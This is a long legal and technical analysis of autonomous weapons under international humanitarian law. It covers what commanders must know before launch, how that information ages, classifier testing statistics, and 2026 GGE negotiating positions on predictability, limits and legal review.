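Some gaps in a decision-maker's knowledge can make the attack unlawful. The ICRC considers it an indiscriminate attack to activate the weapon without knowing what, if anything, besides enemy military vehicles could trigger it. If she knows that the classifier wrongly flags 2% of civilian vehicles, she can weigh that risk. But if nobody has ever tested it on a combine harvester, she can't estimate how likely it is to flag one.

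Testers know what they did not test, and intelligence staff know which roads no drone has covered. Someone condensing a long report into a page for the commander can easily omit this information. At the ICRC's 2016 meeting, one speaker said that every autonomous weapon has a model of the environment in which it can operate and becomes unpredictable outside that environment. A useful briefing would describe the limits of that model in ordinary words, for example "not tested in snow or on farm machinery".

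A commander who launches an autonomous munition cannot know beforehand which vehicle it will find. Sari divides the duty to verify a target into four steps: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether the facts make something a lawful target, and establishing which particular person or object is to be attacked. A commander can do much of the first three in advance for a class of objects, such as one model of tank. The fourth step has to wait until the munition finds something, so she needs to know more before launch about all the vehicles it might encounter.

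### Three published lists

Several authors have tried to list what users of these weapons must know. Moyes's paper for Article 36 contains one such list, and Boulanin and colleagues drew up another for SIPRI and the ICRC. A third comes from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), an organisation of researchers who want limits on military robots. Two of its members, the lawyer Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini, set it out in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, which proposes the contents of a treaty on human control.

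| | Article 36 | Amoroso and Tamburrini | Boulanin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Everything that fits the profile, intended or not | Kind of target, and whether people chose it in advance | Kind of target, and how narrow the profile is |
| Weapon's behaviour | What triggers force, as testers found it | Known and likely limits, plus the reasons for each proposed action | Enough to predict its behaviour and effects |
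| Effects | Number and scale of strikes | No separate item | Type and number of munitions |
| Place | Area, duration and conditions inside it | Presence of civilians, and how quickly things change | Whether users can predict, observe and control it, and enemy interference |
| Military advantage | No separate item | No separate item | No separate item |

All three connect the weapon with the place, and all three consider it a serious problem if users cannot understand the software. They differ on what understanding means. Moyes takes it to mean that the user can predict what the weapon will do. So do Boulanin and colleagues, who say explicitly that she does not need deep knowledge of its inner workings. Amoroso and Tamburrini also want the machine to show how it is processing its data, in terms people can follow, and to give the reasons for what it is about to do. They accept that this may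 be impossible when a defensive gun has to react in a split second, and suggest that in such cases a screen could colour each incoming object according to how closely it resembles a known projectile.

A person deciding whether to activate the weapon will find a prediction of how it will behave more useful than its reasons for attacking a particular truck. Those reasons become available only after the weapon has been activated and has found the truck, though they may help someone who is supervising and can still stop the strike.

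This difference reflects a larger disagreement about how far information can replace human supervision. Amoroso and Tamburrini distinguish five levels of human control, from a person who chooses every target to a weapon that attacks without further human involvement. The level they would require depends on the mission, the place and the machine. They think a person should normally choose each target, but for systems such as Phalanx that defend occupied sites or vehicles, they would accept a supervisor with a veto. They would never accept the lowest level, so even a commander who knew everything in the table would not be allowed to launch a Harpy and leave it alone. Article 36 would permit some unsupervised weapons if users understood them and kept the area and duration small enough to judge. Boulanin and colleagues would require supervision in all but the most static and predictable surroundings.

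Boulanin and colleagues also include the users' training, their mental limits and how they divide the work. One person may handle navigation and another targeting, so in the traffic example a team could have all the necessary facts without any member knowing them all.

None of the lists has a separate entry for military advantage, probably because they are about control over weapons. An information standard that copied any of them would have to add one, because nobody can judge proportionality without knowing the military advantage.

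### Why people are harder than objects

People are harder to classify as targets than objects such as tanks, because a person's legal protection often depends on what he is doing and why, and it can change within seconds. Three categories cause most of the difficulty.

- A fighter is *hors de combat*, or out of the fight, if he is defenceless because of wounds, sickness or unconsciousness. Nobody may attack him.
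- A fighter who clearly expresses an intention to surrender has the same protection.
- A civilian loses protection only while taking a direct part in hostilities.

There is no agreed signal for surrender. The ICRC notes that states disagree even about the white flag, which some take as surrender and others as a request to talk. A soldier putting down a rifle before raising his hands may look to a sensor much like one about to shoulder it. A wounded man may lie still, wave incoherently or crawl towards enemy lines looking for a medic.

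Direct participation is harder still to establish, because it can depend on motive. In the ICRC's example, a civilian who steals weapons from a military base to help the other side is a lawful target while he does it, but he remains protected if he wants to sell them for his own profit. Camera footage of the theft would not show his motive.

This also undermines the error rate. Testers can calculate one for tanks because they can say with confidence which pictures show a tank, but to mark the classifier's answer about the thief as right or wrong, they would have to know his intentions. A developer might instead use something sensors can measure, such as apparent age or sex. Moyes recalls that American assessments of drone strikes reportedly presumed that men of military age were combatants, and he worries that a target profile could include the same assumption.

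A commander who is sure that an area has no civilians no longer has to worry about confusing them with fighters, but some of the fighters may still be wounded or surrendering. Amoroso and Tamburrini discuss the SGR-A1, a robotic gun that South Korea has placed on its side of the demilitarised zone, where there should be no civilians. Even there, they would want a person to approve each target, to check whether anyone is *hors de combat*. Knowing that the zone has no civilians would not protect a North Korean soldier who walks across to surrender.

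A speaker at the ICRC's 2016 meeting suggested, on the other side, that a machine could wait longer than a soldier for further signs before attacking. He was discussing the 2004 battle of Fallujah, where US Marines had a split second to tell civilians from combatants. The ability to wait is an advantage, and a machine has it because it does not have to protect its own life. But waiting helps only if the designers have specified which signs count, and the ICRC argues that nobody can list them all. If the machine passes the extra pictures to a person who then decides, it is no longer acting as an autonomous weapon.

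Restricting autonomous weapons to attacking tanks would reduce the number of cases involving surrender but not eliminate them, because a tank crew can surrender too.

All three lists treat people as a special case, even apart from the objection that having machines kill people violates human dignity. Article 36 favours a ban on target profiles that represent people. Boulanin and colleagues think that attacks on people would probably always need human supervision or direct human control. In August 2026 the ICRC asked the GGE to prohibit weapons triggered by a person's presence, because it could hardly imagine a realistic battle in which they could be used without a significant risk of unlawful attacks. Under an information standard without such a ban, commanders would have to reach that conclusion themselves for each attack.

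## How long the information stays valid after activation

At nine in the morning, a commander who wants to send a loitering munition into a district of farms and small towns may know everything she needs to. She has a current traffic count, the munition's error rates for each type of vehicle and a clear purpose for the attack. If the munition finds its first vehicle at half past ten, the target profile, the warhead and the roads won't have changed. But the traffic count will probably be wrong, and civilians may have moved back into a farmhouse that enemy troops were using at nine.

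Boulanin and colleagues consider the continued validity of the user's assumptions about the target and its surroundings fundamental to the lawfulness of an attack. They note that engineers program the weapon for the environment they expect, so circumstances can also change before activation. Information is therefore already some time old when the commander receives it. A traffic count that was three hours old at a nine o'clock launch is four and a half hours old at half past ten.

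### An area that was empty at launch

Suppose a drone has just shown that a stretch of farmland has no civilians in it, and that civilians enter it at random at an average of two an hour. "At random" means that each person's arrival is independent of the others and equally likely at any moment, which statisticians call a Poisson process. The chance that nobody has entered after *t* hours is then

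chance of no arrivals = e^(−2*t*)

where e is about 2.718. If nobody who enters leaves again, this is also the chance that the farmland is still empty. The last column of the table assumes instead that people stay for random lengths of time, averaging 15 minutes (an exponential distribution).

| Time since the drone looked | Still empty, if nobody leaves | Empty, if people stay 15 minutes on average |
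|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 85% | 87% |
| 30 minutes | 37% | 65% |
| 3 hours | 0.2% | 61% |

When people leave again, the chance settles at about 61%, which is what an attacker would have estimated from local habits without sending a drone. After three hours, the drone's pictures therefore no longer improve the estimate, and the commander is relying entirely on what she knows about ordinary traffic.

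Real arrivals are less regular. If people still arrive at an average rate of two an hour but travel in groups of four, a group comes every two hours on average, and the chance that none has come after thirty minutes rises to 78%. But a mistake then endangers four people instead of one. The rate also changes during the day, because farm workers go home at about the same time. Shelling in a neighbouring town could put hundreds of people on the road at once, which nobody could predict from a traffic count taken on a quiet morning.

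The formula also shows how long a commander can rely on an observation. If she wants a 95% chance that the farmland is still empty, she has about a minute and a half. On a desert track where one person passes every ten hours, she has about half an hour. A single time limit for all attacks would therefore be too long for some places and needlessly short for others.

### Larger areas and repeated strikes

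If arrivals increase in proportion to area, eight people an hour enter a stretch of farmland four times as large, and the chance that it is still empty falls to 37% after seven and a half minutes instead of thirty. This change overstates the added danger of any particular strike, since a small warhead that hits one end would not harm a farmer at the other. The greater difficulty is that the commander's staff have more places to check and cannot keep watching them all.

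The chance of at least one error grows with the number of strikes. Suppose the surroundings have a 95% chance of still matching the briefing at each strike. If the strikes are independent, the chance that the surroundings match at all ten of ten strikes is about 60%.

Successive strikes usually won't be independent, because each one changes the situation. Crews may abandon their vehicles and surrender, and neighbours may run to help the wounded. The military advantage of another strike may also shrink as the enemy loses vehicles or withdraws. By the fifth strike, the munitions may be operating in a situation the commander's briefing did not describe at all.

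### Limiting the mission

One remedy for information going out of date is to keep the mission so short and narrow that the original assessment still holds when the weapon strikes. The other is to have someone keep watching, with the power to cancel the attack. The 18 December draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) included both. Under that draft, States would have limited the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, and would have ensured that people could deactivate the weapon in time or that it could destroy or neutralise itself.

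Each limit makes the weapons less useful militarily. Loitering munitions are useful largely because they can wait, and an enemy who knows that one flies for only ten minutes can keep his radar off until it stops flying. A small search area requires the attacker to know roughly where the target is, while the Harpy can be used without that knowledge. If autonomous weapons may attack only armoured vehicles, the enemy can move troops in ordinary trucks.

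States disagreed about the Chair's proposal to delete the limit on the number of engagements from the draft. According to the United Nations transcript of the morning of 1 September 2026, Czechia said that a system facing many incoming threats may have to engage far more often within a very short time. Italy feared that a limit could lead to a proliferation of systems, presumably because armed forces would need more weapons to strike the same number of targets. Egypt wanted the limit restored because it was one of the few quantifiable and verifiable safeguards in the text.

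Czechia's argument is convincing for a gun defending a base, because the facts are nearly the same for the first rocket and the fortieth. It is much weaker for munitions that hunt vehicles for several hours. In the afternoon session recorded by the United Nations, Norway suggested that a person reauthorise the weapon after a certain number of engagements, so that its results stay in line with what the command intended. This could suit both cases, because the number could be high for a defensive gun and as low as one for a weapon searching a town.

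China wanted to keep the limit on target types but objected to the limits on duration and area, arguing that different battlefields require different approaches. The United States said that IHL imposes no abstract time limits on weapons. It proposed borrowing from the CCW's rules on mines and requiring feasible measures to deactivate a weapon once it "no longer serves the military purpose for which it was activated".

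That wording would not solve the problem of ageing information, because a munition hunting tanks serves its military purpose for as long as there are tanks to find, even if the last report on civilians is a day old. The same mine rules also contain a fixed time limit, which requires at least 90% of remotely delivered anti-personnel mines to destroy themselves within 30 days. States have therefore been able to agree on a number for a particular weapon, although 30 days would be far too long to rely on a traffic count.

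### Supervision and lost links

A supervisor who receives live video can update the information behind an attack and cancel the attack when Article 57 requires it. The weapon can then search for longer, because the attack no longer depends on what someone knew at launch. However, the armed force needs trained people for every few weapons and a radio link that the enemy may detect and trace.

The enemy can also break that link by jamming, which means transmitting noise on the same frequencies so that the video or the commands no longer get through. Hills and buildings can block the signal when a drone descends behind them. The weapon's designers have to decide beforehand what it will do if the link breaks.

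Designers can make a weapon stop when it loses its communications link. China told the GGE that some small autonomous weapons deactivate automatically when disconnected. This protects civilians from a strike that nobody is watching, but it also lets the enemy defeat the weapon with a jammer. Designers can instead let the weapon continue. Türkiye wanted the text to allow for systems that complete their mission when communications are degraded. The supervisor of such a weapon can no longer cancel the attack once the link is lost, and against a well-equipped enemy this may happen in most attacks.

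Finland pointed out that every weapon has a point of no return, after which people can't abort the attack, but said that an autonomous weapon's software can still abort it. The software can respond only to changes that its designers foresaw and the weapon's sensors can measure. For example, the Harpy breaks off its attack when a radar stops emitting, but it would not detect a bus stopping beside the radar.

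Designers could also combine the remedies by letting the weapon continue for a fixed time after its last contact and then abort. On the farmland, a commander who wanted a 95% chance of no civilians would allow a minute and a half, counting from the last clear picture. The enemy could still stop the attack by jamming for longer than that, so some military disadvantage would remain. It would be much smaller in the desert, where a commander could allow half an hour.

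### Drones in Ukraine

Jamming has already led both sides in Ukraine to give drones more autonomy. Kateryna Bondar wrote in a March 2025 report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, that autonomous navigation had raised the share of Ukrainian drones hitting their targets from between 10% and 20% to around 70% or 80%. The share rose because the drones no longer needed constant manual control and a stable link. A rule requiring a working link until impact would forgo this gain.

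On many of these drones, the pilot selects a target on the screen and software steers the final approach. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells a module that does this for about the last 500 metres. At 72 kilometres an hour, a drone covers that distance in 25 seconds. That is the longest gap between the pilot's last useful look at the target and the impact, and it occurs when the link fails as soon as the software takes over.

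Very little information goes out of date in 25 seconds. If an average of two people an hour enter an empty area, the chance that someone enters in that time is about 1.4%. But a soldier can surrender in 25 seconds, or a car can pull up beside the target. The tracking software might also switch to another object, and a pilot without video could not correct it. Under the GGE's 2026 characterization, a drone used this way would probably not count as a LAWS, because a person determined the specific target.

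Ukraine's military intelligence reported in June 2025 that Russia's V2U drone can search for and select targets by itself. When it does, nobody has looked at the particular target before the drone chooses it. The last human assessment dates from launch or earlier, so the interval is the whole flight. After thirty minutes, the chance that the farmland in the example is still empty would be 37%, compared with more than 98% for the drone that a pilot aimed 25 seconds before impact.

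A rule based on the age of the last human assessment would distinguish the two drones better than one based only on whether a weapon had lost contact, because both can keep going without a link.

### One attack or many

The legal duties to verify targets and weigh civilian harm apply to an "attack". Article 49(1) of Additional Protocol I counts any violent act against the adversary as an attack, whether it is offensive or defensive, but doesn't specify when an attack begins or ends. This rarely matters for a rifle shot, but if a group of munitions flies for three hours and strikes eight vehicles, whether the strikes count as one attack may determine whether the commander needs a single briefing or a separate one for each vehicle.

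On one view, an attack begins when the weapon detects or selects a target, so each vehicle involves a new attack, which begins when no person is deciding anything. Boulanin and colleagues think the attack begins at activation, because from then on the weapon endangers everything in the area that fits its target profile, whether or not its sensors have detected it yet. They cite a 1982 survey about landmines by the International Society for Military Law and the Law of War, whose members generally felt that an attack occurs whenever a mine directly endangers someone.

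Their view usefully places the legal duties at a time when a person can carry them out, but it leaves open how much a single activation may cover. If the three-hour flight is one attack, one briefing covers all eight strikes. A state might also describe a week-long patrol by a hundred munitions as one attack, and brief the commander on Monday for a strike the following Sunday.

Some existing rules work against this. A longer attack prolongs the duty to cancel, and the commander must estimate the expected civilian harm for the whole period, which becomes harder as the period lengthens. The ICRC would let her assess several strikes together only if they belong to one operation with defined limits. Article 51(5)(a) prohibits bombardments that treat clearly separate military objectives in a town as a single objective, but the rule fits imperfectly here because a munition that selects each vehicle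 separately does not treat them as one objective.

Other practice favours the broad reading. The United Kingdom and Germany, among others, declared when joining the Protocol that military advantage means the advantage expected from an attack as a whole, not from isolated parts of it. These declarations concern the value of a large operation, and attackers must still check individual targets. But a commander who adds up the harm and advantage of eight strikes may accept a strike that would have been excessive on its own.

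The GGE did not resolve this on 1 September. In the morning, the United States said that any use of a LAWS is necessarily an attack. That means the rules on attacks apply, but it leaves open whether a long mission is one attack or several. In the afternoon, Israel objected to a sentence that might require a human determination in "each specific use", arguing that people can also exercise judgement through measures taken before use. On Israel's reading, the law might not require a briefing for each activation.

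An information standard could avoid much of the dispute over how to count attacks by requiring a new assessment after a set time or number of strikes.

### The September 2026 exchange

Israel objected to a sentence from the Chair that allowed people to exercise control directly or indirectly, provided they determined from the attack's anticipated effects that using the weapon would comply with international humanitarian law. Austria said it could not accept wording that made a one-off authorisation sufficient. Switzerland and Brazil also argued that a prior assessment was not enough.

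Ireland proposed a replacement, according to the United Nations transcript of the morning session. Humans would have to keep the judgement needed to determine that the weapon's effects would be lawful, and the "capacity to give effect to that judgment throughout the operation of the system". The proposal expressly did not require constant direct control. Ireland argued that the gap between the human judgement and the use of force widens the longer a weapon operates, so a determination made once before activation means less and less. It added that existing state practice already met the proposed standard.

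Singapore doubted this. According to the United Nations transcript of the afternoon session, its delegate said that an air-defence system may have only seconds before incoming threats arrive, too little time for a person to intervene meaningfully. He thought the Irish wording implied constant human control, which would contradict the notion of autonomy. Germany and Finland also wanted to remove the words "throughout the operation of the system". Norway replied that the wording meant only that if the law requires a judgement at a certain time, people must be able to apply the result to the weapon at that time.

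Singapore is right that nobody can approve or veto every shot under such conditions. Each engagement lasts seconds, but an air-defence system may stay on for hours. A commander using C-RAM cannot stop a particular burst of fire, but she can switch the system off when an airliner changes course towards the base. On Norway's interpretation, being able to do this would seem to satisfy Ireland's text.

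The objection is also weakest for weapons that search for a long time, where the information problem is worst. A three-hour search usually leaves time for someone to look again, if the link works, while a delay of a few seconds adds almost nothing to the age of the commander's information. Before the group adopted its report on 4 September, Türkiye recorded its understanding that the text does not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use, according to the United Nations transcript of that day. Ireland had said the same about its own proposal.

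The ICRC gave more weight to limits. It wanted those in the draft to be a minimum for every autonomous weapon, with details varying from case to case, because it reads IHL as requiring control over a weapon's effects, but not necessarily direct control over the weapon. It stressed that the draft set no maximum area or duration, so states would have considerable freedom even if the limits were mandatory.

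Australia and South Korea, among others, did not accept that every measure applied in all circumstances. The United States took a position in between. It said that a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the expected effects and measures to limit civilian harm are always necessary, but that intervening during operation or deactivating the weapon is sometimes not feasible. When neither is feasible, limits set before launch become more important because they don't depend on contact with the weapon.

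The ICRC also wanted to restore an earlier restriction to objects that are military by nature, because other military objectives are more likely to have become civilian by the time the weapon strikes. Under this restriction, the commander's information about a target's status would stay valid much longer, since a tank is normally still a military objective after three hours, while a farmhouse may have stopped being one. She would still need a short mission or a working link to know whether a family had taken shelter beside the tank since activation.

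## Whether the weapon's behaviour can be known in advance

The commander who sends a loitering munition after armoured vehicles relies on the testers' figures of a 95% detection rate and a 2% false-alarm rate. She can send another drone to update her traffic count, but she can't check these rates herself. They come from trials that ended before she received the weapon, perhaps in another country and season, and they help her only if the munition behaves over her district as it did on the test range.

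### Four technical terms

Drafts of the GGE's text would have asked states to ensure that autonomous weapons are predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. According to the United Nations transcript of the afternoon of 3 September 2026, a representative of the University of Nottingham defined each word for the group. The table paraphrases these definitions and applies them to the munition.

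| Term | Nottingham's definition | Example | When it helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Probability that the weapon functions correctly and has its anticipated effects | It classifies 98 of 100 civilian vehicles correctly | Before the attack |
| Predictability | Reliably anticipating its outputs, behaviour and performance in foreseeable conditions of use | Testers know that it flags more tractors at dusk | Before the attack |
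| Explainability | Understanding its inputs, outputs, behaviour and performance in those conditions | Engineers know that it reacts to engine heat and ignores the gun barrel | Before and after |
| Traceability | Recording, keeping and reconstructing its inputs, outputs and behaviour | A log shows which image made it dive | Mostly after |

The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), a working paper for an earlier GGE session, distinguishes reliability, which is how often a system fails, from predictability, which is how it will perform in a particular circumstance. Suppose two munitions each wrongly flag 2% of civilian vehicles as targets. The first makes these errors only with high-sided trucks after dark, while nobody has found a pattern in the second one's errors. The two are equally reliable, but the first is more predictable, so a commander can avoid its errors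 by attacking in daylight.

The ICRC also distinguishes between knowing how a system works and knowing the outcome of its use. The outcome is uncertain with any autonomous weapon, and machine learning can make it uncertain how the system works as well.

Pakistan explained on 2 September why it wanted all four terms. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate linked predictability and reliability to the human judgement before an attack, and traceability and explainability to establishing afterwards who was accountable. This is broadly right, but traceability and explainability can also help before an attack. Engineers who discover that a classifier relies on the wrong feature can retrain it before anyone uses it, and logs from one attack can improve the forecast for the next.

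Engineers call a system "traceable" when its development, its data and the logic behind its outputs can be reconstructed. According to the United Nations transcript of that afternoon, the United Kingdom's delegate said that the word was likely to be misunderstood, as it did not generally mean tracing a weapon back to a responsible person. A perfect log of the munition's flight could therefore leave investigators unsure who had authorised the attack.

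### Why learned recognition fails differently

If a Harpy attacks the wrong radar, an engineer can look up the entry in its signature library that matched and correct it.

Rules that people write can still be badly wrong. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado near the Kuwaiti border, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found that the Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile. The computer's criteria covered many such missiles from around the world and were much broader than the threat from Iraq required. But someone reading those criteria before the war could have seen how broad they were.

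To train a machine-learning classifier, developers show a neural network many labelled pictures, and an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers, often millions of them, until its answers match the labels. The developers choose the pictures and labels, but they don't write the rule the network ends up applying, and they often can't work it out from the numbers afterwards. In 2019 the ICRC warned that image-recognition systems make mistakes a person never would, because they do not understand meaning or context. The best vision models have improved greatly since then, but a small munition may have to run a much simpler one.

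One common cause of failure is a battlefield that looks different from the training images. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) calls this distribution shift, meaning that the data a system receives in use follow a different distribution from its training data. For example, a classifier trained on summer photographs of tanks in open fields may be given images of tanks in snow, under camouflage nets. It will usually still output a label, sometimes with high confidence.

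A classifier can also learn a feature that happened to appear with the target in its training data. 한겨레21 gives the hypothetical example of a weapon trained to find riflemen that has learned to detect people holding long, stick-like objects, and so might attack someone with an umbrella or a crutch. Another weapon, trained on military trucks covered in snow, might attack a civilian truck under a white sheet. Testers will miss this kind of error if their test pictures come from the same collection as the training pictures, because the misleading feature works there too. To find the error in the first example, they would have to anticipate that a crutch could be mistaken for a rifle and deliberately include pictures of people with crutches.

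An enemy will search for such errors. The testers' 95% detection rate applies to ordinary military vehicles, not to ones the enemy has altered. An enemy who finds a paint pattern that makes the munition overlook one tank can paint it on every tank, and the detection rate may fall to almost nothing. The enemy can also put cheap decoys among civilian traffic to draw the munitions there.

Using several systems together adds errors that testing each one separately would not reveal. Suppose two drones must both classify a vehicle as a target before a munition attacks it, and each wrongly classifies 2% of civilian vehicles as targets. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong about 0.04% of the time. But if they run the same software and view the vehicle from a similar angle, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and the combined rate may stay close to 2%. The weapons also change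 each other's surroundings. The first strike leaves burning wreckage, which a second munition might mistake for a hot engine.

### How much recognition from the air degrades

Most published measurements come from civilian research. *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025), a survey of a decade of work, compares detectors on photographs taken from the ground and from the air. Cascade R-CNN's accuracy was 50% lower on a collection of drone images than on two standard ground collections, and Faster R-CNN's accuracy fell by 30% on a different aerial collection. The survey attributes the losses to high altitude and the characteristics of the cameras.

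Those detectors date from 2018 and 2015, so nobody should apply the percentages to a munition built in 2026. *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (2026) reports that newer detectors also lose accuracy when the geography changes, but existing test collections cannot show why. The images in one widely used collection come disproportionately from certain places and periods, so a change of place may also bring a change of season, light or building style. A commander would want to know the cause, because she can wait a few hours if it is the angle of the sun but may need a different weapon if it is the colour of the soil.

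Larger models may not remove the problem. Foundation models are large networks that developers adapt to many tasks. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* cites recent benchmarks suggesting that even those built for a particular field can cope with only some kinds of shift.

Researchers have done little testing of how detection systems perform in bad weather. *AegisBench* (2026), a study of how well drones find people in search-and-rescue work, describes the closest earlier test on the same kind of images. That test added fog, snow, ice and motion blur to the pictures, but only as a single check, and did not measure how accuracy changed as the fog thickened. The same gap exists in air defence, where ground cameras are used to detect drones. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) reports that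 developers build and evaluate most such systems in clear air, although users will encounter fog. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026) reports that drone-detection datasets often lack seasonal variety and bad weather, and that performance can fall substantially in conditions outside the training data.

The public evidence therefore shows the direction of the change fairly well but its size poorly, and the size matters a great deal. If fog cut the munition's detection rate from 95% to 48% and doubled its false alarm rate to 4%, a flagged vehicle would be as likely to be civilian as military once the district held 120 civilian vehicles, rather than 475.

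Designers could add software that compares incoming images with the training data and aborts the attack when they differ too much. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* examines existing tools for this and measures how long they take to raise an alarm, since a warning is useless once the munition has dived. Such a monitor would help with snow, but less with the man on crutches, because the image as a whole may look normal.

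### What 300 clean trials show

Suppose testers run 300 independent trials of the munition and see no failures. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is

chance of no failures in 300 trials = (1 − *p*)^300

A weapon that fails in 1% of uses has a 4.9% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure, and a weapon that fails more often has a smaller chance. If a weapon completes all 300 without failing, statisticians would therefore say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 1%. A single failure would raise that limit to about 1.6%.

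A limit of 1% is weak protection against a rare but grave error. If the munition mistook one school bus in a thousand for a troop carrier, it would still get through 300 trials without a failure 74% of the time, even if every trial used a bus. If such munitions encountered 5,000 buses during a campaign, they would attack about five. To show with the same confidence that the error rate is below one in a thousand, testers need about 3,000 trials without a failure, and for one in ten thousand they need about 30,000.

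The mix of trials also matters. If only three of the 300 vehicles were buses, the test shows almost nothing about buses. Testers can improve on this by including many of the objects that would be worst to hit, such as buses and ambulances, and reporting a separate limit for each.

The trials must also be independent. If testers fly past the same ten vehicles thirty times each, and the classifier always gets a given vehicle right or always gets it wrong, they have only ten independent trials. Ten trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 26%.

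These limits hold only for conditions like those of the test. Three levels each of light, weather, season, altitude and terrain make 243 combinations, and testing each one 300 times would take 72,900 trials, more than anyone will fly. Simulations can run that many at little expense, but they contain only what their programmers included, so a success in simulation is weaker evidence than a success in a real flight. Testers can still use simulated failures to decide what to investigate on a real range.

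The GGE disagreed about how closely the tests should resemble the battlefield. According to the United Nations transcript of 2 September, the Chair explained that the draft limited testing to simulations so that states would not turn a battleground into a testing ground. In a joint statement that the United Nations recorded that afternoon, Utrecht University and the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security feared that a recent deletion would let states test in a narrow range of environments unlike the real ones. They proposed the words "representative and anticipated operational environments". The UK wanted simulations only "when necessary", because other methods might establish how a weapon would perform. The joint statement's wording fits the statistics best, since tests without failures in one environment don't guarantee the same result in another, whatever the testing method.

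### Software updated in the field

If the manufacturer retrains the classifier to recognise tanks in snow, the 300 clean trials apply only to the old version. Retraining can change numbers throughout the network, so the new version may be better at tanks and worse at tractors. Testers can repeat the old trials, but a good result is weaker evidence if the developers used the same pictures to guide the retraining. Correcting a hospital's coordinates on a no-strike list needs much less testing, because it doesn't change the classifier.

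A weapon's behaviour is harder to know in advance during wartime. If the enemy changes its camouflage every two weeks and a full set of tests takes a month, an armed force has to choose between fully tested software and up-to-date software. A weapon that kept learning after activation would be even harder to assess, because nobody could test the version that carries out the attack.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a legal review of new weapons, and the GGE disagreed about when a modified weapon needs a new review. The June draft called for a review of changes that affect how a LAWS identifies, selects and engages targets, or that alter its anticipated effects. Pakistan said that reviewing changes mattered more for autonomous systems than for any earlier weapon. The United Arab Emirates wanted reviews only for changes with a "substantial" impact, so that minor amendments would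 not trigger one automatically, while the UK preferred "material", which it considered more familiar to legal reviewers. Russia wanted to delete the clause because it thought the ordinary duty of review already covered such changes.

The United States also preferred deleting the clause, but according to the United Nations transcript it proposed an alternative, under which states should review modifications that could make every use of the weapon unlawful or "substantially change the circumstances in which it may lawfully be used". This wording would serve a commander well because she needs to know those circumstances. But a lawyer can't tell from a description of an update whether it has changed them. Somebody has to test the new version first, so any threshold for legal review, whether "material" or "substantial", depends on an earlier rule about testing. 한겨레21 found that the group's final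 report did not keep the clause.

### From the test range to the commander

Test results first matter legally in the review. Article 36 requires states to determine whether international law would prohibit a weapon's use in some or all circumstances, so the reviewers may approve the munition for open country in daylight and refuse it for towns. To set such conditions, they need the raw results and need to know what the testers left out, because "98% accurate" alone is not enough to base them on.

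An official can then certify a particular software version for the conditions that the reviewers accepted. Trainers should let crews practise with the weapon's known failures as well as its successes. Staff can turn the conditions into written limits on use. The commander might read, for example, that version 4 has passed tests in daylight with at least three kilometres' visibility, that nobody has tested it in snow, and that she may not launch the munition if it is running any other version. To follow this, she has to know the weather and the version number, but does not have to understand confidence limits.

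The GGE's draft included guidance, training and instructions for those in the responsible chain of command. According to the United Nations transcript, the UK wanted these to apply across the whole chain, and particularly to the people operating the weapon. That seems sensible, because the officer who sets the limits may not be the operator who notices fog.

Secrecy can interrupt this chain at several places. A force has good reason to hide that smoke blinds its munition, since an enemy who knew would use smoke. A manufacturer may refuse to show a foreign buyer its training data because the data would be valuable to competitors. The buyer can still run its own trials, but without the data it has to guess which conditions the developers neglected, and it may not be told about every change in an update.

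The UAE asked the GGE to keep any exchange of practices on legal reviews voluntary and to protect national security and intellectual property. This is reasonable between governments. These concerns are a much weaker reason to withhold information within a single armed force, because a commander can follow an instruction not to launch in smoke without learning how the sensor works. Legal reviewers need more detail, and a buyer could require test reports, notice of each update and the right to test it in the contract. A state without the expertise or bargaining power to secure these terms may have to rely on the manufacturer's claims.

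### How predictable is predictable enough

In August 2026 the Chair suggested removing "adequately" from the sentence on predictability and reliability because some delegations found it ambiguous. Türkiye objected on 2 September. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate said that "absolute predictability is not a realistic technical standard for learning systems", and that the sentence could be read literally as demanding a guarantee that no complex system can give. The next day's draft restored "adequately" before "reliable" but not before "predictable", and Türkiye repeated its objection.

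Türkiye is right about absolute predictability, since no finite number of trials can show that a failure rate is zero. Its reference to learning systems needs qualifying, because developers usually stop training a classifier before they deploy it. The fixed network then generally gives the same answer to the same picture. The uncertainty comes mostly from pictures that nobody has tried, and testers can reduce it.

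Pakistan answered on 3 September that it was "not seeking absolute predictability" and was open to qualifying the word, according to the United Nations transcript. It insisted only that people cannot anticipate a weapon's effects unless the weapon is predictable. Switzerland asked how anyone could assess collateral damage without being able to predict those effects. The two sides therefore disagreed less than it seemed. Pakistan's argument shows why some predictability is necessary, but not how much.

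Australia, the UK and several others wanted to qualify the predictability requirement with a word such as "adequately" or "sufficiently". France had proposed a qualifier, and Singapore and Japan supported it. Australia gave the best answer to the question of what the predictability has to be adequate for. In the United Nations transcript, its delegate said that a system must be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement and to ensure that its functioning and effects comply with IHL. Under this test, a classifier that would be unacceptable over a town could be acceptable in a gun that shoots down rockets over the open sea. But each state would decide for itself what is adequate, perhaps without publishing its reasons. A state could make the word more precise by stating the largest error rate it will accept for each kind of object, the confidence it requires and the conditions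 it has tested.

Türkiye treated "to the extent feasible" as another acceptable qualifier, but it would have a very different effect. If a munition's behaviour in snow cannot be predicted, the munition is not sufficiently predictable for use there, and the commander should not launch it. Under "to the extent feasible", the state could argue that it had done everything possible to predict the behaviour, and launch anyway.

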